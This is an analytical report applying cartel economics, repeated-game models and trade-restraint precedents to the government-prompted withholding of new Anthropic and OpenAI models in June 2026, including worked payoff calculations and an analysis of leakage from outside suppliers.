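# Joint withholding of frontier AI models under government pressure: when it holds and when it breaks down

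## What joint withholding is and how it could last or fail

In June 2026 the US government held back the newest AI models of two rival companies within two weeks of each other. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using two new systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer. On 26 June OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government lifted the restriction on Anthropic's models on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

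Joint withholding means that several competing AI companies, or labs, hold back finished models from the public at the same time. Most of the concepts for explaining why such a restriction lasts or fails come from economists' work on cartels and trade restraints, which examines how rival firms restrict supply together. But the labs in June did not withhold their models voluntarily, which affects how far those concepts apply.

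### Training, using and releasing

A lab can hold back a model by declining to train it, use it internally, or release it. OpenAI gave an example of the first in August 2026, when it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

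Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a model still in development, such a system is already working and producing value.

Here, "withholding" means that a lab does not offer a finished model to the public, though training and internal use may continue. The June restrictions mainly concerned release, but the order to Anthropic also covered foreign nationals on its own staff, so it restricted some internal use.

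A lab that withholds a model can still use it to write code and run experiments for the next one, and Kwon and Casper argue that this makes internal deployment "upstream" of whatever the public gets later. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that labs may choose to cut back outside release and keep their best systems for their own research to gain a competitive advantage. If they are right, withholding hurts a lab less than the lost sales suggest. OpenAI's conduct in June does not fit the prediction well, since the company said it wanted GPT-5.6 on general sale within weeks, but a lab whose models did more of its research might be more willing to withhold them.

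Release is also the easiest of the three to police. Kwon and Casper point out that a model on the market produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use produces no such signals, and regulators learn of it mostly when companies choose to tell them. A government can check the market to see whether a lab has put a model on general sale, but it would need inspectors or a lot of trust in the lab to know whether the lab is training a model or using one internally.

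Withholding can also be partial. A lab may give a model to nobody, to a short list of approved customers, or to everyone in one country. Breaking the arrangement is called defection. A restricted lab defects when it releases a model, or widens access to it, while the arrangement prohibits doing so.

### Cartels, export restraints and open-weight models

A cartel is a group of independent firms that restrict output or fix prices to earn more than they would by competing. Levenstein and Suslow, in their encyclopedia entry *cartels*, list three problems that a cartel faces from the start: agreeing on terms, keeping members from cheating, and dealing with newcomers willing to sell what the members withhold. Cartels last five to seven years on average, but many collapse within a year or two and a sizeable minority last over a decade. The rewards can be large. Levenstein and Suslow cite Connor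 and Lande's survey of price studies, which puts the median overcharge at about 25 percent.

A voluntary export restraint (VER) is a limit on exports that the exporting country adopts under pressure from the importing country. UN ESCWA's *Voluntary export restraints (VER)* gives the OECD definition, under which the exporter accepts the limit to avoid a mandatory one, and either governments or industries can make the agreement. VERs are less voluntary than the name suggests. *Voluntary Export Restraints (VERs)*, a page from the textbook International Trade Theory and Policy, explains that exporters offer them to appease the importing country, usually at its insistence.

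Governments once used voluntary export restraints (VERs) for cars, steel and semiconductors, in what the WTO's *Safeguard measures* calls the "grey area" of trade law. Article 11 of the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* now forbids member governments to seek, take or maintain such restraints, and a further clause forbids them to encourage companies to set up private equivalents. That clause evidently exists because a government could get much the same result by pressuring companies directly.

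That is why the VER is a useful comparison for AI. OpenAI's June preview was similar in that the government asked, the company agreed, and the company presented its agreement as the best route to a wider release. But the purposes differ. A VER protects the importing country's producers from foreign rivals, whereas in June the US government restricted American companies, citing national security in Anthropic's case.

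An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. The files contain the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training produces. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that downstream users can modify the model without restriction. Open weights matter for withholding mainly because, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress, nobody can recall such a model once its developer has released it. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off when the order came because its customers held no copy, but it could not have cut off users who had already downloaded an open-weight model. If a lab defected by publishing its model's files, no later penalty could restore the restriction on that model.

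### Who starts the limit, polices it and profits from it

The members of a private cartel start it themselves because they expect to gain, whereas neither lab asked for the limits of June 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given no specific details of its security concern, and called the situation a misunderstanding. OpenAI took a milder tone in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but also wrote that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default.

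Joint withholding in June was also policed differently from a cartel. Cartel members mostly monitor one another, though Levenstein and Suslow note that they often have a third party, such as a trade association, handle the information when they distrust each other's figures. They punish cheating mainly by starting a price war, which hurts the punishers as well as the cheat. In June, the government did the monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the US Commerce Department, tested GPT-5.6 before the limit came off, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

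How much control the government had is less clear. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies were in the preview and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Approval would let officials veto individual customers, while sharing names would only let them monitor who was taking part.

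Unlike a cartel, a security restriction is not meant to raise producers' profits, but it can still raise prices by reducing supply. A government can therefore unintentionally create a scarcity gain, the extra profit that producers make when all of them supply less. It is not clear that the June limits created much of one, because Anthropic's other models stayed on sale and customers who could not get the newest system could use those instead. Firms with a comparable, unrestricted product were more likely to benefit.

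Private cartels and government limits are harder to separate in practice than in definition. States have often helped form cartels, and cartels have sought tariffs and regulations from states to keep outsiders away. So a limit that begins as a government order could become one that the firms defend. Anthropic objected to the order but wrote in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process. The company seems to be worried about unsafe models, but its position also means that at least one restricted lab opposed this particular restriction and not the power to restrict.

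### A hub and its spokes

Rivals can hold back together without talking to each other. Competition lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke arrangement when competing firms (the spokes) coordinate through a common trading partner (the hub). The OECD's *Roundtable on Hub-and-Spoke Arrangements* (2019) includes a British example. The toy maker Hasbro wanted two competing catalogue retailers, Argos and Littlewoods, to charge its recommended prices, but each feared that the other would undercut it. Hasbro spoke to them separately, told each that the other had agreed, and kept checking that both stuck to the prices.

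In American case law, a "rim" connecting the spokes turns a set of separate dealings into an agreement among rivals. One sign of a rim, according to OECD's *Executive Summary of the roundtable on Hub-and-Spoke arrangements* (2020), is that firms act on condition that their competitors do the same. *Hub-and-Spoke Arrangements* (2019), from the business lobby group Business at OECD, argues that a network of bilateral restrictions without a rim is not a cartel, though it may dampen competition somewhat.

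A government is not a trading partner in this sense, so the comparison is about structure, not legal guilt. The events of June 2026 looked like two spokes without a rim. Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI a request, on different dates and with different terms. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the release was staggered because the federal government had asked for it. Neither company's public statement mentions any understanding with the other.

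A restriction might last longer if the labs agree to it with one another, because their promises could survive a change of government. If they instead answer separately to one government, they can only guess how it will next treat them and their rival. If it frees one lab first, the other loses customers while it waits, and if it loses interest altogether, no agreement is left to hold anyone back. But because the government sets the terms, the labs do not have to bargain over them or trust each other, which cartels often struggle to do.

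A rim, meaning an understanding between the labs themselves, could still form later. Officials might assure each lab that its rival will stay restricted as long as the lab itself does, much as Hasbro reassured its two retailers. That would give each lab a new reason to comply.

### Three outcomes

A restriction on several labs can end up in one of three ways:

1. The labs come to want it, and would mostly keep to it even if nobody checked.
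2. The labs obey, but only while the government polices them.
3. It breaks down, and the public gets the withheld model or a close substitute anyway.

Labs would come to want the limit if each did better when all held back than when all released, and if none expected enough profit from releasing first. Their public statements are weak evidence of whether they want it, because a company that privately welcomed a restriction would be unlikely to tell its customers. Their behavior once they are free to release is better evidence. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the day after Axios reported that the government had lifted the limit, which suggests that the company had been waiting for permission and had not come to want the limit.

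Research on cartels looks discouraging at first for joint withholding that relies on policing. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow estimated which factors make a cartel more likely to end, and separated the cartels that antitrust authorities broke up from those that ended because of defection, quarrels or new entrants. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to end in the second way. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were significantly less likely to break up. They conclude that cartels that have to punish members are not stable.

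This probably applies only partly to governments. Some of those cartels may have punished members because the cartels were already failing. A price war also costs the punishers money, while a government that penalises a lab gives up little revenue. A policed restriction could therefore last for years if officials stayed willing to enforce it, but that willingness could weaken if the politics changed or the restriction no longer seemed to achieve anything.

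### Two routes to breakdown

A restriction can break down when a restricted lab defects, or when outside suppliers (producers the restriction does not bind) sell or give away what the restricted labs are withholding. Leakage is the share of the withheld supply that outside suppliers replace. Chinese labs are the obvious candidates, but an outside supplier can also be domestic. Between 12 and 26 June, OpenAI was an outside supplier under the order against Anthropic, and Anthropic argued that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what had alarmed the government. Restricting a second lab removes one outside supplier, but only for the models that the restriction covers.

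Economists have disagreed about what most threatens cartels. George Stigler's 1964 article treated the temptation to cheat as the main source of instability. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed studies of actual cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and found that cheating occasionally breaks them up, but that entry by outsiders and the need to adjust the deal as conditions change are bigger challenges. Their encyclopedia entry adds that rapid growth and unexpected shocks undermine cartels more than predictable swings in demand. These findings suggest that joint withholding is hard to sustain in AI, where the market grows fast and a new model can change what customers expect within months. The usual defence against entry is also weaker in AI, because a state can put a tariff on foreign steel at the port but has no comparable checkpoint for an open-weight model that anyone can download.

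The two routes can reinforce each other. As outside suppliers win over a restricted lab's customers, the lab has less to gain from waiting and more reason to release early or lobby against the restriction. If the government then gives way, the restriction ends without any lab defecting. So when a restriction officially ends, the government may have finished its checks and got what it wanted, or it may have concluded that customers were getting the same thing elsewhere. Telling these apart requires evidence about what customers and outside suppliers were doing during the restriction.

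## When keeping to the restriction pays a lab

A restricted lab with a finished model has an obvious reason to release it before its rival does. Whether it does so depends largely on what it would lose afterwards. Economists study such choices as repeated games, in which the same players face the same decision repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier choices. The game below has two labs and uses made-up profits to keep the arithmetic easy.

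### Two labs and four profits

In each period a lab either withholds its new model or releases it, and its profit depends on what the other lab does:

- C if both withhold
- N if both release
- D if it alone releases
- S if it alone withholds

If D > C > N > S, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they play only once, each earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. So both release and earn N, although both could have earned C by withholding.

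Repetition can change this, because if one lab releases today, the other may stop withholding tomorrow. Both labs could withhold until one defects, and then both release for good. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the classic source for this kind of threat. As Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) put the result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, the threat can support any outcome that every player prefers to the one-period equilibrium, if the players are patient enough.

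The measure of patience is the discount factor, δ. A dollar of profit next period counts for δ dollars today. A lab that withholds for ever alongside its rival earns C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1−δ). A lab that defects earns D once and N in every later period. Keeping to the arrangement pays at least as well if

C/(1−δ) ≥ D + δN/(1−δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D−C)/(D−N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the minimum weight a lab must give to future profit for withholding to pay. With C=10, N=6 and D=18, a lab that defects gains 8 at once and loses 4 in every later period, so the critical discount factor is 8/12, or about 0.67. S does not affect this threshold as long as it is below N, which means that a lab whose rival has released wants to release too.

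Interest rates alone would rarely push a lab's δ below 0.67. At 10 percent a year, profit a year from now still has a weight of 0.91. But δ also includes the chance that the arrangement won't exist next period, perhaps because the government drops it. If a lab's δ would otherwise be 0.95 and it sees a 30 percent chance of this each period, its effective δ is 0.665, just below the threshold.

If a defecting lab faces a one-time expected penalty of 5, which could be a certain fine of 5 or a one-in-four chance of a fine of 20, its immediate gain from defecting falls from 8 to 3, and the critical discount factor falls to 3/7, or 0.43. An expected penalty of 8 would remove the gain. Labs that already earn more by holding back together therefore need only a modest expected penalty from the government to keep to the restriction.

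Carrying out the threat hurts both labs, which weakens it. After a defection each earns 6 when they could go back to earning 10, so they have good reason to forgive and start again. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players who can renegotiate may never carry out a punishment like this, which limits how much cooperation the threat can support. Two labs that expected to resume cooperating before the next generation of models would have less to fear from breaking the restriction on this one.

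### When withholding loses money

It is unclear whether C exceeds N for AI labs. If both labs withhold their new models, both keep selling their older ones. C would be higher if competition passed most of the new models' value on to customers, leaving the labs with the launch costs and little of the benefit. If the new models brought in a lot of new spending, N would be higher.

Suppose N is higher, with C=4, N=6, D=18 and S=2. A return to free release is now no threat, because it would raise each lab's profit from 4 to 6. Harsher threats don't help either. Fudenberg and Maskin note that a player's average profit in any equilibrium must be at least the amount the others cannot stop it from earning. Here a lab can always earn at least 6 by releasing, so without a penalty, joint withholding fails however patient the labs are.

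The labs might instead take turns as the only releaser, which would give each an average of 10 a period. This arrangement is usually ruled out by assuming that D+S is less than 2C, a condition that *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) sets out for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, D+S is 20 and 2C is only 8. If any breach led to free release, turn-taking would hold at a discount factor as low as 0.33. In practice, it might look like an agreed launch calendar, and both models would reach the market even if the government wanted to keep both off it.

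So the government has to supply the threat. Suppose that a lab pays a penalty for every period in which its new model is on sale. The penalty reduces both D and N, with these results:

| Penalty per period | Best choice in a single period | Joint withholding possible from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release, whatever the rival does | Never |
| 3 | Release, whatever the rival does | δ = 0.92 |
| 8 | The opposite of what the rival does | δ = 0.75 |
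| 12 | The opposite of what the rival does | δ = 0.50 |
| 14 | Withhold, whatever the rival does | Any δ |

With a penalty of 14, a lab whose rival withholds gets 18−14=4 from releasing, the same as from withholding. With any higher penalty, withholding is the better choice, and the labs don't need to be patient, trust each other or know what the other is doing.

With a penalty of 8, releasing alone earns 10, withholding alone earns 2, and if both release each loses 2. In a single period, one lab releases and the other withholds. The labs can use this unequal outcome as a punishment. If one defects from joint withholding, the other releases in every later period, and the defector has to withhold and earn 2 a period, since releasing as well would lose it money. Keeping to the arrangement pays if 4/(1−δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1−δ), which gives δ ≥ 0.75. Fudenberg and Maskin credit the economist Dilip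 Abreu with the general idea of answering any deviation with the equilibrium that is worst for the player who deviated.

This punishment doesn't have the weakness that Farrell and Maskin identified, because the lab that carries it out earns 10 and has no wish to forgive. It would be a poor result for the government, though, because one of the models would stay on sale indefinitely while its maker paid the fines. The arrangement also depends on the government continuing to fine labs after the restriction has visibly failed. If officials gave up at that point, the labs would go back to earning 6 each, and a defector would face no punishment beyond the first fine.

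A single fine followed by free release has to be much larger, because it must cancel both the immediate gain of 14 and the extra 2 that a lab earns in each later period. That comes to 32 at a δ of 0.9 and 52 at 0.95. The required fine therefore rises the more a lab cares about the future, whereas patience helped to hold the arrangement together when C was 10.

This is why the sign of C−N distinguishes a cartel from a policed restriction. If it is positive, the labs benefit from the restriction, and fear of losing that benefit can keep them to it even when enforcement is weak. If it is negative, both labs would be better off without the restriction, and they keep to it only because someone outside the group penalizes release.

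The sign is hard to observe. OpenAI released quickly in July once the government had lifted its limit, but that fits both cases, because a lab without an understanding with its rival wants to release in either game. It would be more telling to know whether a lab lobbied for a limit that bound everyone when it could have had no limit.

### More labs, slower detection and a known end date

Adding firms usually makes collusion harder. In the simplest case in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), n firms sell an identical product at identical cost and share the cartel's profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the rest takes the whole market for one period, and the price war that follows eliminates all profit. Collusion therefore holds only if firms' discount factor, the weight they place on next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least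 1−1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. It rises because each extra firm shrinks the others' shares of the collusive profit and gives a defector one more rival to take customers from.

AI models are not identical products, so the exact numbers don't carry over, and the evidence on real cartels doesn't fit the formula neatly. Levenstein and Suslow report a study of US price-fixing cases in which 52 percent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. They suggest that trade associations explain much of this, because large cartels usually had one to organise them. A government that monitors the labs partly fills that role. It would still need a stiffer penalty for a larger group if a lab that released alone could take customers from four withholding rivals instead of one.

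Detection matters because a defector profits until the others respond. If a defection in the first game goes unanswered for two periods, the critical discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.82, and at four periods it is 0.90. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, argued that enforcing a cartel is basically a matter of detecting price cuts, and that cartels with poor detection have to settle for prices only a little above the competitive level. If a restriction is hard to monitor, labs may likewise have to settle for a shorter delay or a smaller cut in access.

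Stigler also showed why small-scale cheating is hard to catch. If the chance that a rival hears of any one secret discount is p, the chance that it hears of at least one in n is 1−(1−p)ⁿ. If p is 1 percent, a rival has a 63 percent chance of hearing about discounts given to 100 customers, and is almost certain to hear if there are 1,000. A lab could not put a frontier model on general sale unnoticed, but if it gave early access to only five extra companies, the chance of exposure at the same 1 percent would be about 5 percent.

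Secrecy also leads to mistaken punishments. Ivaldi and colleagues give a simple model in which each firm sees only its own sales, and demand sometimes disappears for no observable reason. A firm with no sales can't tell whether demand has disappeared or a rival has cut its price. It has to start a price war either way, because otherwise a rival could cheat and blame weak demand. If demand disappears with probability µ, two firms need a discount factor of at least 1/(2(1−µ)) to collude, so collusion is impossible if µ is above 50 percent. A lab under a limited preview could have a milder version of this problem if it lost a large customer and couldn't tell whether a rival had secretly offered something better. An inspector with access to both labs' customer lists could settle the question.

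In theory, a known end date does the most damage to cooperation. In the final period, the labs have no future cooperation to protect, so both release. Because both expect this, they have no reason to withhold in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains this as backward induction. With C=10, a limit that both labs expect to end on a fixed date would collapse immediately unless the government enforced it. However, Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge that experiments and anecdotes both point to cooperation in long games with a fixed end, and they show that a small doubt about whether a rival is fully rational can be enough to support it.

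The unraveling also depends on the last period having only one possible outcome. In the game with a penalty of 8 there are two, one with each lab as the sole releaser. Suppose the labs agree to withhold until the last two periods and then take one turn each as sole releaser. Each earns 10+2=12 in those two periods. A lab that defects earlier gains 6 but forfeits its turn and earns only 2+2=4 in the last two periods, a loss of 8. If the labs care about the future nearly as much as the present, withholding therefore lasts until the last two periods. Fudenberg and Maskin mention a general result of this kind by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna.

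With a penalty of 14 or more, the end date makes no difference, because withholding is already a lab's best choice in each period taken by itself. A government can announce an end date without weakening its restriction only if the penalty is large enough that labs would withhold even if they ignored future payoffs.

### Growth, booms and a lead that goes stale

In a growing market, future profits are large relative to current ones, so firms should be less willing to break an arrangement that protects those profits. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if profits grow at a rate g each period, the critical discount factor for two identical firms falls from 1/2 to 1/(2(1+g)). In the withholding game with C=10, growth of 50 percent a period would lower it from 0.67 to 0.44.

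Growth helps in the formula only if the number of firms stays fixed, and fast growth tends to attract new ones. Levenstein and Suslow cite research on British industries in which collusion was most common in markets growing moderately, and less common in those growing or shrinking rapidly. Japanese export cartels tended to be shorter-lived when growth was faster. So it would be risky to count on growth to help in AI.

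Unlike steady growth, a temporary boom increases the gain from cheating now without increasing the later losses. Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner modeled this effect in 1986, and their model implies, oddly, that price wars break out when business is good. If all profits in the withholding game double for one period and then return to normal, releasing first during that period gains 16 instead of 8, while the later losses stay at 4 a period. The critical discount factor therefore rises from 0.67 to 0.8. For a lab, the dangerous moment could be when many large customers are choosing a supplier at once.

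A lab also has less reason to keep to the restriction if something newer could make both withheld models worthless. In the simplest case that Ivaldi and colleagues consider, an innovation wipes out the existing firms with probability ρ each period, and two identical firms need a discount factor of at least 1/(2(1−ρ)) to sustain collusion. The same adjustment raises the threshold in the withholding game from 0.67 to 0.67/(1−ρ). At a one-in-five risk each period the threshold is 0.83, and at one in three it reaches 1, so no lab is patient enough. This risk seems to deserve more weight in AI than in most industries that have had cartels, because new models appear so quickly.

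A lead can also fade gradually while releases are frozen, because the lab that is behind has time to catch up. This affects the labs unequally. Suppose the leading lab would earn 24 by releasing alone and the other would earn only 14, with C=10 and N=6 for both. The leader's critical discount factor is 14/18, or 0.78, and the follower's is 0.5. The arrangement therefore fails if the leader is not patient enough, even when the follower is. Ivaldi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about firms that differ in quality, and their remedy is to give the better firm a larger share of the market. A government could do something similar by letting the leading lab serve more customers during the restriction, although the other lab would surely object. A single fine for all labs would have to be high enough to deter the one with the most to gain.

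### Internal use and the backlog

A lab can use its model internally whether it withholds or releases it, so internal use doesn't make withholding more attractive relative to release. If internal use is worth 3 a period, it adds 3 to each of C, N, D and S, so the differences between them stay the same, as does the penalty needed to keep the labs complying. Withholding with internal use allowed does leave a lab better off than a restriction that also bans internal use.

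Internal use of a model affects a lab's choice only if withholding the model makes that use more valuable. The most likely reason it would is that withholding frees chips for research, since chips can't run research while they serve a popular model to customers. If these extra chips are worth 3 a period to a withholding lab in the earlier game where withholding loses money, C rises from 4 to 7 and S from 2 to 5, while N stays at 6 and D at 18. C is now larger than N, so the labs could in principle keep to the restriction without any penalty if their discount factor is at least 0.92. Secrecy could have a similar effect if release would help competitors copy what the model can do.

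By contrast, a ban that also covers internal use makes defection more attractive. If internal use is worth 3 and only a releasing lab has it, the gain from releasing alone rises from 14 to 17, and so does the penalty needed to deter it. The government would also have to enforce the ban on internal use, which is the hardest activity for it to observe. Such a ban may still be worthwhile for safety reasons.

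Internal use also lets labs keep improving their models. If training continues during the restriction, each lab accumulates improvements that customers haven't seen, and the reward for releasing first grows. Suppose D starts at 18 and rises by 2 each period, while C stays at 10 and N at 6. The critical discount factor is 0.80 after four periods and 0.86 after eight. In the game where withholding loses money, the penalty needed to deter a lone release rises from 14 to 22 after four periods and 30 after eight. A fine that deters a release in the first month of a restriction may therefore be too small by the end of the year.

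When the restriction breaks or the government lifts it, labs may release their withheld models all at once. A lab whose rival has just released earns S while it waits and N once it follows, so it has a strong incentive to follow immediately. It also has little reason to release its models in order, because few customers would pay for an older model if a newer one were ready too. The public would then see one large jump in capability instead of several smaller ones, which could be worse for safety than the delayed releases would have been. A shortage of chips to serve customers might spread the launches out, as might lifting the restriction in stages.

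### Where the models fit labs badly

The biggest problem is probably the assumption that the market resets after a defection. In the first game, the defector earns 18 once and then 6 a period, the same as its rival. But a company that has rebuilt its software around one lab's model may not switch when the other lab releases its own a month later. If the defector kept enough of these customers to earn 9 a period afterwards, the critical discount factor would be 8/9, or 0.89. If it kept enough to earn 10 or more, it would defect however patient it was. On the other hand, the rival has a finished model and can respond in days, whereas a manufacturer might need months to add capacity. Which effect is stronger depends on how quickly customers commit to a model.

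The models also assume that firms care only about profit. Labs say they care about harm too, and a lab that believed its own warnings would put a higher value on C than its financial accounts show. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models such a lab in a cybersecurity game. The lab chooses between releasing a model to everyone, releasing it early to defenders only, and withholding it from everyone. Defenders then race to patch software flaws before attackers exploit them. The lab's payoff is the benefit to defenders minus the business it loses through the delay.

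In Landolt and colleagues' game, early release to defenders was best for both the defenders and the lab. Keeping the model from everyone gave the defenders no head start, because both sides were left with older tools. The capability estimates came from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so the result depends on how accurate those estimates are. The game also has only one lab, with no competitor to take its customers. Still, the result suggests that a limited preview hurts a lab less than a complete block, since the lab keeps some sales and some of the safety benefit. In the withholding game, that means a higher C and so a smaller penalty.

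In the game, the penalty is also fixed and known to both labs. In June 2026, it was unclear what the US government would have done to a lab that released its model anyway. A vague threat may deter a cautious company more than a published fine would, but it gives each lab little basis for judging whether its rival will comply.

### How long cartels last, and why they end

Cartel records are the best available test of these ideas, since each cartel had to solve a similar problem. In the samples in Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review, average cartel lifetimes range from 3.7 to 10 years. Japanese export cartels, which had active state support, lasted longest on average. Across nineteen industries with detailed case studies, the mean was 14 years but the median was only six, because a few cartels survived for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

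*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* covers 81 international cartels that US or European authorities convicted. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. Samples like this probably miss many cartels that collapsed before anyone noticed them, so the true averages may be lower.

Cheating ended fewer of these cartels than one might expect from the game. In the case studies, it accounted for under 10 percent of breakdowns, while new entrants caused just over a third and disputes over terms about a quarter. In larger samples, cheating and disagreement together account for between 24 and 59 percent, but the data mostly don't separate members that broke the deal from members that couldn't agree on a new one. Among the 81 convicted cartels, only six ended mainly because of cheating, after an average of 7.7 years. Many of the others tolerated cheating. Members of the Sugar Institute, an association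 of American refiners, could accuse one another of violations there, and they mostly ignored violations or matched them.

This finding is consistent with the theory. Cheating may rarely end cartels because those that couldn't control it never got started, and those that lasted had put a lot of effort into monitoring. But the finding suggests that labs could keep to a restriction for a long time and still see it break down in a dispute over its terms, such as which models it covers or who gets early access.

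The evidence on patience is mixed. Changes in market interest rates had no clear effect on the 81 cartels, which is consistent with interest rates alone rarely making a firm too impatient to collude. But members close to bankruptcy were too impatient to keep colluding. A lab that needed a successful launch to raise its next round of funding might also stop withholding, however profitable joint withholding would be in the long run.

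These lifetimes are only a rough guide to a government restriction. Levenstein and Suslow leave out state-run cartels such as OPEC because states have goals besides profit and tools that private firms lack. Many of the cartels they study had to hide from the law or couldn't rely on it to enforce their agreements, while a lab that withholds a model under a government order has legal backing.

The official cause of a cartel's end can also be misleading. Almost 80 percent of the 81 cartels ended with antitrust action, but in some cases a member had reported the cartel because it was no longer profitable. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already under indictment over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, a feed additive. A large producer had refused to join that cartel, which by then had little effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc did not report a second cartel, in methylglucamine,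 whose two members controlled the entire world market. In the terms of the game, C had fallen close to N in the methionine cartel but was still far above N in the methylglucamine cartel.

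## How suppliers outside the restriction weaken it

Outside suppliers can weaken a restriction on AI labs, much as one large producer weakened the methionine cartel. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much such outsiders take from a restricted group. Britain's restriction of rubber exports in the 1920s illustrates how the damage builds up over time.

### What outsiders leave for the restricted group

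Residual demand is the amount that customers still want from the restricted group at a given price, after outside suppliers have sold all they want to at that price. A higher price shrinks it in two ways, because customers buy less and outsiders sell more. The elasticity of residual demand is the percentage by which the group's sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. It equals

(e + (1−s)h) / s,

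where s is the group's share of the market, e is the elasticity of market demand and h is the elasticity of outside supply.

Suppose e=1, h=2 and the group sells 70 of the 100 units on the market. If the price rises by 1 percent, customers buy one fewer unit and outsiders increase their sales from 30 units to 30.6. The group loses 1.6 units, or 2.3 percent of its sales. If the group sells only 40 units, outsiders add 1.2 units and the group loses 2.2, or 5.5 percent of its sales.

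A profit-maximising seller sets its margin, as a share of the price, at one divided by this elasticity. The group's best margin is therefore about 44 percent of the price when it has 70 percent of the market, and about 18 percent when it has 40 percent. The margin falls because a group with a smaller share of the market bears more of the cost of raising the price and gets less of the benefit. Customers and outsiders are equally sensitive to price in both cases.

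In the same example, if the group with 70 units withholds 16 of them, the price rises by about 10 percent and outsiders add six units. Leakage, the share of the withheld units that outsiders replace, is 6/16, or 37.5 percent, and the market loses only ten units. For the group with a 40 percent share, leakage would be about 55 percent.

Leakage also depends on how long outsiders have had to respond. If they can barely expand in the first year, h might be 0.2 instead of 2, and leakage for the larger group would be only 6 percent. Leakage then grows as outsiders add capacity, which Korean memory-chip makers did after the US–Japan agreement of 1986, so a restriction can seem to work in its first year and still fail later.

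A cartel can tolerate some outside supply as long as it still earns more than it would under competition. A government that restricts a model for security reasons has a harder problem, because it wants to keep a capability away from certain people. Even if outsiders replaced only a tenth of the withheld supply, the restriction would fail if their customers included the attackers the government was worried about.

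### Why rivals would rather stay outside

*On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) shows why firms often don't join others in holding back output, even when doing so together raises profits. In its model, all firms have the same costs and sell the same product. Some form a cartel and choose the price that maximises their joint profit, given what the others will sell. The rest take that price and sell as much as they like. Outsiders always earn more than members, since both get the higher price but only members cut their output. The paper cites George Stigler's remark that the promoter of a merger can expect "almost every encouragement" from other firms, "except participation".

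This does not mean that every cartel falls apart. When a member leaves, the cartel shrinks and the price drops, which may cost the leaver more than it gains from selling freely. d'Aspremont and colleagues define a cartel as stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member would earn more by leaving, once the price had adjusted (internal stability).
- No outsider would earn more by joining, once the price had adjusted (external stability).

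They prove that with a finite number of firms there is always a stable cartel, though it may be small. In their worked example, demand at price p is n(1−p), and each of the n firms has costs of q²/2 when it produces q. If the industry has at least four firms, the only stable cartel size is three. With ten firms, the three members raise the price by 2.3 percent and earn 2.3 percent more than under competition, while each outsider earns 4.7 percent more. Neither has reason to switch, because a member that left would earn 2.0 percent more than under competition and an outsider that joined would earn 4.2 percent more. If all ten joined, each would earn 33 percent more than under competition, but any one of them would do better by leaving.

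The number of firms makes a big difference. If there are only four, the stable group of three raises the price by 16 percent. This is somewhat encouraging for joint withholding, since only a few labs produce frontier models. But this result assumes that firms are free to leave the group. A government can force the labs in its own country to stay, so the stability conditions matter more for other governments deciding whether to restrict their own labs.

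Agreements between governments have a similar problem. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce and concluded that they can do little when many countries share the resource. A paper from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization illustrates Barrett's approach with ten identical countries that can each cut pollution. Without a treaty, each country's net benefit is 3,800. The stable treaty has three members, which get 4,600 each, while the seven free riders get 6,200 each. A free rider that joined would get only 5,600, so none does. The treaty raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

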